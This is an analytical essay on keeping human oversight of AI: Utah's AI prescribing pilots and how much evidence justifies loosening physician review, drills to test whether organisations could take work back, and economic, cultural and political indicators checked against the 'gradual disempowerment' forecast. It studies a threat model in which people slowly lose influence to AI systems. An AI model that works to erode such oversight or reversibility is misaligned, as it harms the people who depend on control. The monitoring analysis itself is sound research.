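The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slightly different description, in which two physicians approve each prescription at first and at least 10% are sampled monthly in the last stage. The office says pilots advance based on evidence, not a schedule. To move on from prior approval, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a rule that should have blocked a prescription.

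These are good rules, but 100 patients is a small test. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The evidence on hard stops could be weaker still. If 10 of the 100 patients should trigger one, an AI that misses a quarter of hard stops would still catch all 10 about once in 18 tries.

Physicians can also agree with the AI because of automation bias. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve a treatment she would not have chosen. The case for loosening oversight after the 100th patient would be stronger if physicians examined the same photographs and answers without seeing the recommendation, and if they also caught wrong prescriptions an auditor had planted. Before moving to samples, the state should check how patients' skin was doing some weeks later and whether the reviews had found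 any problems that prior approval would have prevented. A major update to the AI would weaken all this evidence, because the first 500 patients would have been treated using a different version.

The samples have to be large enough to reveal a decline. If Nolla wrote 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 20. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong, a month's sample would have only a one-in-three chance of including one, and three months of samples would raise the chance to 70%. That delay may be acceptable for acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would not be for heart drugs.

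The handover can be reversed in several ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. After a severe adverse event, a pilot returns immediately to full review by physicians. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and the other parties (2026) limits Nolla's permission to 12 months, so somebody has to decide to continue it. This is a useful safeguard because most organisations keep using AI unless they decide to stop.

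Doctors outside the pilot have less power. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in its letter that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, and complained that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complicated cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

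The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it did influence the handover. It now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the state. The office also now requires Doctronic's AI to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to lighter review. Previously, 250 in total was enough.

### What it takes to go back

The right to reverse a decision is of little use without enough people to do it. If Nolla grew to 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians reviewed 10% of them at five minutes each, the reviews would take about 17 hours a month. If a serious event then returned the pilot to full review, they would take about 167 hours, and the company would have to find more physicians immediately or make patients wait. Those physicians would know how to do the work, since doctors all over Utah still treat acne.

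In other cases, people may also have lost the knowledge needed to do the work themselves. In March 2019 hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, which refused to pay them. Many of its plants went back to working by hand and on paper, and the BBC reported that retired workers came in to help because they remembered how. Ten years later, the company might not have found anyone who did.

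An organisation can work out how long it could cope. If N cases arrive each day, staff can handle C of them without AI, and the organisation can tolerate a backlog of B, then it has

B / (N − C) days

before it is in serious trouble. Suppose the housing office gets 150 applications a day, its remaining staff can process 60 by hand, and it can let 900 pile up. It has ten working days. If new staff need six weeks of training, the office can't take the work back, whatever its contract allows.

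A drill would measure C, the number that managers are most likely to get wrong. The office could switch off the software for a few days without advance warning and give the work to whoever is on duty. An independent panel would compare the speed and accuracy of their decisions with records from before the office used AI. The drill should include some unusual cases, because staff may manage the routine ones from a checklist. It should also test whether anyone knows who is allowed to order the switch-off, whether staff can access the files without the software, and whether the written procedures are up to date.

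A hospital or a power station can't take such risks with real cases, so its staff would need a simulator, or a copy of the system running on old data. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies. If a drill goes badly, the organisation can train more people and repeat it, or give the AI less of the work until enough staff can do that work again.

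## Are economies, cultures and states coming to depend less on people?

A country can't hold a drill to find out how it would manage without AI, as a hospital can, so researchers have to look for signs in statistics. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring workers' share of income, AI's share of output and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. For culture, they suggested counting how much popular material AI creates and how many people have relationships with AI. For politics, they suggested tracking the complexity of laws, AI's role in courts and policy, and how well democratic procedures still work.

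### Workers' share of income

American workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Their share was about 63% for much of the late twentieth century. The series leaves out farms and government, so it differs from the broader measure that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable at around 60%.

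The forecast predicts that workers' share of national income will fall, but most of the ten-point fall in the U.S. came too early for chatbots to have caused it. Phillips' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least six of the ten points came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Tax Foundation found that capital's share of income made its largest jump in 2020 and 2021, also before ChatGPT.

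Labour's share can fall while workers get richer, because

labour's share = hourly pay / (price of output × output per hour)

Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Workers' share of output should therefore have fallen by about 1.7% of its level, or 0.9 percentage points. This is approximate because the pay figure is adjusted for consumer prices instead of the prices businesses charge. Workers gained a little but lost ground relative to everyone else. Relative disempowerment would begin this way, but many ordinary booms follow the same pattern.

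Economists at the New York Fed think the recent fall in labour's share of income is ordinary. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compared it with recessions before 2000, when the share rose during the recession, fell in the recovery and rose again later. The path since the pandemic looks similar so far. The economists also found that the share fell within industries, rather than because business moved to industries that pay workers a smaller share. That doesn't rule out AI, since a law firm that replaced its paralegals with AI would also lower the share within its industry. The data end in 2025, before the latest record lows. If the economists are right, the share should recover as the expansion continues.

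The economist Jared Bernstein is less sure that labor's share of income will recover. Writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, he points out that low unemployment used to help workers win a bigger share but hasn't this time. He also cites Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall since 2000 to tax changes. Many owners of medical practices and finance firms changed their companies' legal form, so their pay now counts as profit, which lowers labor's measured share without reducing the owners' influence.

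Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling a fall in labour's share the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents. The reasoning starts from a standard model in which companies respond to cheaper machines by using proportionately more of them, so the shares of income stay the same. If machines can replace people more easily than the model assumes, labour's share falls. In symbols,

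capital income / labour income = c × (wage / cost of capital)^(σ − 1)

where c is a constant and σ measures how easily companies can swap one for the other. The standard model sets σ to 1, so the ratio never changes. If σ were 2 and the cost of capital halved relative to wages, the ratio would double, and a labour share of 53% would fall to 36%. So a falling share is what anyone should expect if agents replace workers on a large scale. It is a poor marker of agents all the same, because the share also fell for two decades without them.

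Workers' share of income has fallen worldwide, not only in the United States. The International Labour Organization calculated that workers' income grew 53% while productivity grew 58%, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). Much of that period also came before generative AI.

### What the economy makes, and for whom

If the economy stopped serving people, consumer spending should make up a smaller share of it. In the United States, consumer spending was about 68% of output in 2024, close to the 70% that Kulveit and colleagues give as normal. Americans were spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, 6% more than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026).

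The history of consumer spending's share of GDP makes this indicator hard to interpret. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) puts the share at nearly 82% in 1932, when the Depression had left millions of Americans without work, and below 55% in 1942, when the government was buying tanks and aircraft. People were in charge in both years, and they were hardly more powerful as consumers in 1932.

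The quarterly figures are also too rough to show a turn. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 had consumer spending growing at 3.8% and the whole economy at 3.4%. A month later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of overall growth to 4.3%, a revision more than twice as large as the original gap between consumer spending growth and overall growth.

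Investment has changed much more. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7% in that quarter and spending on computers and related equipment at 37.4%, while home building shrank by 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres displaced housing. If so, this is an early case of AI outbidding people for something they need, as the absolute version of the forecast predicts. But Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the decline to high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Comparing home building in counties with and without new data centres would help to test these explanations, though it would miss any nationwide rise in mortgage rates caused by heavy borrowing for data centres.

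Kulveit and colleagues wanted statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from labour and capital. The American national accounts have no such category, though they do record what companies spend on software and computers. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House estimate that AI investment added 1.3% to US output in the first half of 2025, but that figure measures spending on building AI rather than the value of what AI produces.

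AI's share of output would be hard to define. Suppose a bookkeeper charges £100 for a set of accounts and pays £2 for the AI that helps her. Without it, she could have done only half the work in the same time. AI's share of her output is 2% if a statistician counts what she paid for it, and 50% if he counts the work she could not have done without it.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* measures something narrower, whether people hand a whole task to Claude (automation) or work on it with Claude (assistance). In the first edition, from early 2025, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were assistance. Automation had edged ahead by August 2025, at 49% to 47%, but fell back to 45% that November, with assistance at 52%. The chatbot figures therefore show no steady move towards automation. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, 77% of use was automation in August 2025, but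 these businesses choose tasks that suit automation. Handing over a task also need not mean losing influence over the result.

### Jobs where AI is strong

Call centres are a good test because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

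Contact centres and other outsourcing firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association, cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies in rich countries may be moving calls abroad as well as automating them. The Philippine figure includes firms that do other office work, so it could hide a fall in call-centre jobs.

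American employers attributed 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced between January and October 2026 to AI, or about 20%, the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) reported. In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 cuts to AI. But in October 2026 they attributed only 1,265, the fewest of any month that year. Employers may also blame AI for cuts that are really due to poor sales.

Overall employment has barely changed. Global unemployment was 4.9% in 2025, the same as in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though there were signs that it was replacing younger workers in some industries. He also says in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) that much depends on whether AI becomes a cheap commodity or enriches the owners of a few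 companies. If it enriches those owners, many people would be left with little, because the poorer half of American households hold only about 2% of the country's wealth.

US productivity growth isn't yet a sign that AI is replacing workers en masse. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter with no increase in hours worked, but since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, almost exactly its average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026).

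### Are students giving up on skills that AI may replace?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. Students may be doing this with computing. The number of undergraduates in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

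The fall was 18% over two years, which implies about 7% in the first year and 12% in the second. Graduate programmes lost 27% over the same period, but many of their students come from abroad, so visa problems may explain much of that.

After the dot-com crash, with no AI involved, the number of new computer science majors at leading American universities fell by half between 2000 and 2006, and later rose to new records. Students were reacting to a bad job market, and they may be doing so again. The forecast would gain support if enrolment stayed low after hiring recovered, or if it also fell in other subjects where AI is strong and jobs are still plentiful. A student who switches to nursing is still investing in skills, so the fall in computing could also be a sensible adjustment.

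### Who makes culture, and who consumes it

AI produces a large share of new culture but a much smaller share of what people choose to read or hear. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English web articles through a detector and estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new ones. The share rose quickly after ChatGPT came out, then levelled off in 2024. Graphite also found that people had written most of the articles that ranked well on Google. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-made, but that these made up only about 0.5% of listening. Most of those plays were fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties.

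In 2025, the software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 21% of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-made. Viewers do see this material, because YouTube's software picks it for them, but a single new account is a poor guide to what regular viewers watch.

Kulveit and colleagues were right to ask about widely consumed content, because even a million songs have no influence if nobody plays them. AI detectors also make mistakes, and they are least reliable on articles that a person and an AI wrote together.

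AI has started to change how people write and speak. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or heavily edited about 24% of the text in corporate press releases and 18% in consumers' complaints about financial companies. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined hundreds of thousands of recorded talks and podcasts and found that speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. This shows that people can pick up habits from AI, though they can do so without changing their opinions.

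A change in what people believe would matter more. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Opinions may converge if many people use the same few models, or harden and move apart if each model flatters its user. The paper acknowledges that which effect will dominate is hard to predict, so neither more agreement nor more polarisation would count against its concern. To test it, researchers would have to specify the expected direction beforehand.

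Many young people have already used AI as a companion. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had done so and 68% had asked AI for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to try it.

About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the other 7% had used an AI companion, 26% of the whole group would have had both such a friendship and experience with a companion. That is about four-fifths of those who had used a companion, so for most users AI has not replaced all their friends. The question covers anyone who has tried a companion even once, and a single survey can't show a trend. Kulveit and colleagues also wanted to track how deep these relationships are,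 which would require asking whom people turn to first, or whose advice they follow when a friend and an AI disagree.

### Governments that use AI

Many cases of governments using AI have been documented, but there is no good count of them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise its laws. That year two American federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a system that drafts decisions on unemployment benefit appeals for an official to review.

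In all these cases, people still had the authority to decide. Porto Alegre's councillors could have rejected the law, and might still have passed it if they had known an AI wrote it. The judges' mistakes came to light because lawyers read the rulings and objected. There is no record of how often officials change what the AI drafts, or why.

Governments were automating decisions about benefits before chatbots. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated Australian scheme known as Robodebt wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people because it averaged their income over the year. Courts, campaigners and eventually a royal commission exposed it, and the government repaid the money. The scheme shows that a government can automate a harmful decision on a large scale, and that people could still force it to stop, though this took about four years.

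Public consultation may be more vulnerable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the effort of writing to an agency used to keep the number of letters manageable. AI removes most of that effort. Suppose staff can read 2,000 comments and receive 2,000 genuine ones. If somebody adds 18,000 plausible fakes, each genuine comment has only a one-in-ten chance of being read. Campaigns submitted fake comments in bulk even without modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake.

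Officials can use AI to sort responses to public consultations. In 2025 the Scottish government used a British government tool called Consult to group more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures into themes, which were much like those officials found themselves. Such tools let an agency take account of everyone who responds, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the software then helps determine who gets heard. They explain how citizens' views could stop affecting decisions, but do not measure whether this has begun.

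There is little evidence that AI has made officials less responsive to citizens. In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's emails. If legislators can't tell AI emails from citizens' emails, they may eventually discount them all, but the experiment took place too early to show that.

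Governments may also have been unresponsive to the public before ChatGPT. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy. Other researchers dispute this, partly because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Low responsiveness in 2026 would be weak evidence of a decline without a comparable measurement from before ChatGPT.

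Some related indicators were already getting worse. Countries' respect for the right to organise and bargain collectively fell by 6.4% between 2015 and 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division. Laws had also been growing longer and more complicated for decades before AI could draft them, so their complexity would be a poor sign of AI's influence.

The state's financial dependence on people is easier to measure. In the 2024 fiscal year, personal income taxes and payroll taxes made up about 84% of US federal revenue. As long as that holds, a government that let its people become unemployable would soon run short of money. That share includes tax on investment income, so it would fall more slowly than wages.

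### What has moved and what has not

The table gives a recent value for each of the main indicators. Where a figure has not moved in the predicted direction, the last column gives a reason the forecast might still be right.

| Indicator | Value and date | Direction | Gradual disempowerment predicts | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers' share of business output | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 | Down to a record low | A fall | Older trends, tax changes, the business cycle |
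| US consumer spending as a share of output | About 68%, 2024 | Little change | A fall | Owners' spending could replace workers' for years |
| Global unemployment | 4.9%, 2025 | No change | A rise, perhaps late | Displaced workers may take worse jobs |
| Claude conversations that automate a task | 45%, November 2025 | Up, then down | A rise | Changes in who uses Claude |
| Call-centre employment worldwide | 5.3% below December 2023 peak, reported October 2026 | Down | A fall | Better websites, fewer calls |
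| US undergraduates in computing | Down more than 12%, autumn 2026 | Down | A fall | A weak job market for programmers |
| New English web articles by AI | About half, 2025 | Up, then level | A rise | Many have few readers |
| AI music on Deezer | 34% of uploads, about 0.5% of listening, November 2025 | Uploads up | A rise in listening | Fraud |
| Young people who have used AI as a companion | 33%, 2026 | No trend available | A rise | Curiosity, existing loneliness |
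| US federal revenue from income and payroll taxes | About 84%, 2024 | Little change | A fall | Profits from AI are still small or lightly taxed |
| Government decisions drafted by AI | Scattered cases | Probably up | A rise | Officials may still decide |
| Officials' response to citizens | No current series | Unknown | A fall | It may have been low before AI |

The indicators that have clearly changed are mostly about production and work: labour's share of income, call-centre jobs, computing enrolment and the amount of AI-made text and music. Total employment, consumer spending and the state's reliance on taxpayers have hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with the early stage of a gradual loss of human influence, but also with AI being a normal technology that changes some jobs and leaves people in charge.

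Several of the most useful quantities seem to have no regular public measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much AI takes part in lobbying. Companies could report unsupervised spending from their payment records. Decisions made mainly by AI are harder to count, because a board that approves an AI's plan will usually record the decision as its own.

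### Dashboards

A few projects try to collect such figures in one place. *Tracking AI Influence*, which was built around gradual disempowerment, aims to show key indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society alongside recent news about disempowerment. Having one public page makes it harder for anyone to cite only the numbers that suit them. But the project doesn't track what people can still achieve, and its news feed will mostly contain alarming stories, because the news seldom covers cases such as a council overruling its software.

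The Budget Lab at Yale has a narrower tracker, which compares changes in the mix of American jobs since ChatGPT's release with changes after the arrival of computers and the internet. In October 2025, the lab reported no discernible disruption. The comparison with earlier technologies helps because jobs are always changing, and a chart that starts in 2022 would make any change look like an effect of AI. Anthropic's index, by contrast, shows in detail what people ask an AI to do but not what happens to their jobs.

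A better dashboard would show, next to each indicator, which value would support the forecast and which would count against it. It would also include data from before 2022, and its front page would keep indicators whose values have not changed.

### Would the warning come in time?

Labour's share would give a late and imprecise warning. Statisticians publish it more than a month after each quarter ends and then revise it. The Indeed Hiring Lab reported a figure of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which was later revised to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026). That 0.4-point revision is large compared with the one-point fall over the next two quarters.

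The invented economy from earlier, in which AI-run activity grows by 25% a year, illustrates how slowly the change could show up in wages. They fall from 60% of the total to about 55% after five years. But in the 2000s labour's share fell by roughly 0.6 points a year without chatbots, and a decline at that rate would account for three of the five points, leaving only two as possible evidence of something new. Over the same five years, the AI-run part would grow from 5% to nearly 13% of the economy, which would be much easier to notice if anyone measured it.

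Comparing industries could give better evidence of AI's effect than any national figure. If labour's share fell by four points in industries that use AI heavily and by one point in the others, the three-point difference would suggest that AI had contributed, provided labour's share had moved similarly in both groups before 2022. Researchers would still have to check that the AI-heavy industries had not also had more tax relabelling, which is common in finance and professional services.

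Enrolment changes earlier, because students choose courses according to the jobs they expect to find. Someone who doesn't start a computing degree in 2026 wouldn't have joined the workforce until about 2030, so universities and employers have several years to respond. But enrolment reflects students' expectations, which can be mistaken, as they were in 2002 about the future of programming.

Repeating Kreps and Kriner's experiment every year would cost little and could reveal a decline in the state's responsiveness to people long before an election did. Researchers could send officials ordinary requests and record how many they answer, how long they take and whether a person deals with the problem. They would need to start soon, because each year without a measurement makes it harder to know what was normal before AI.
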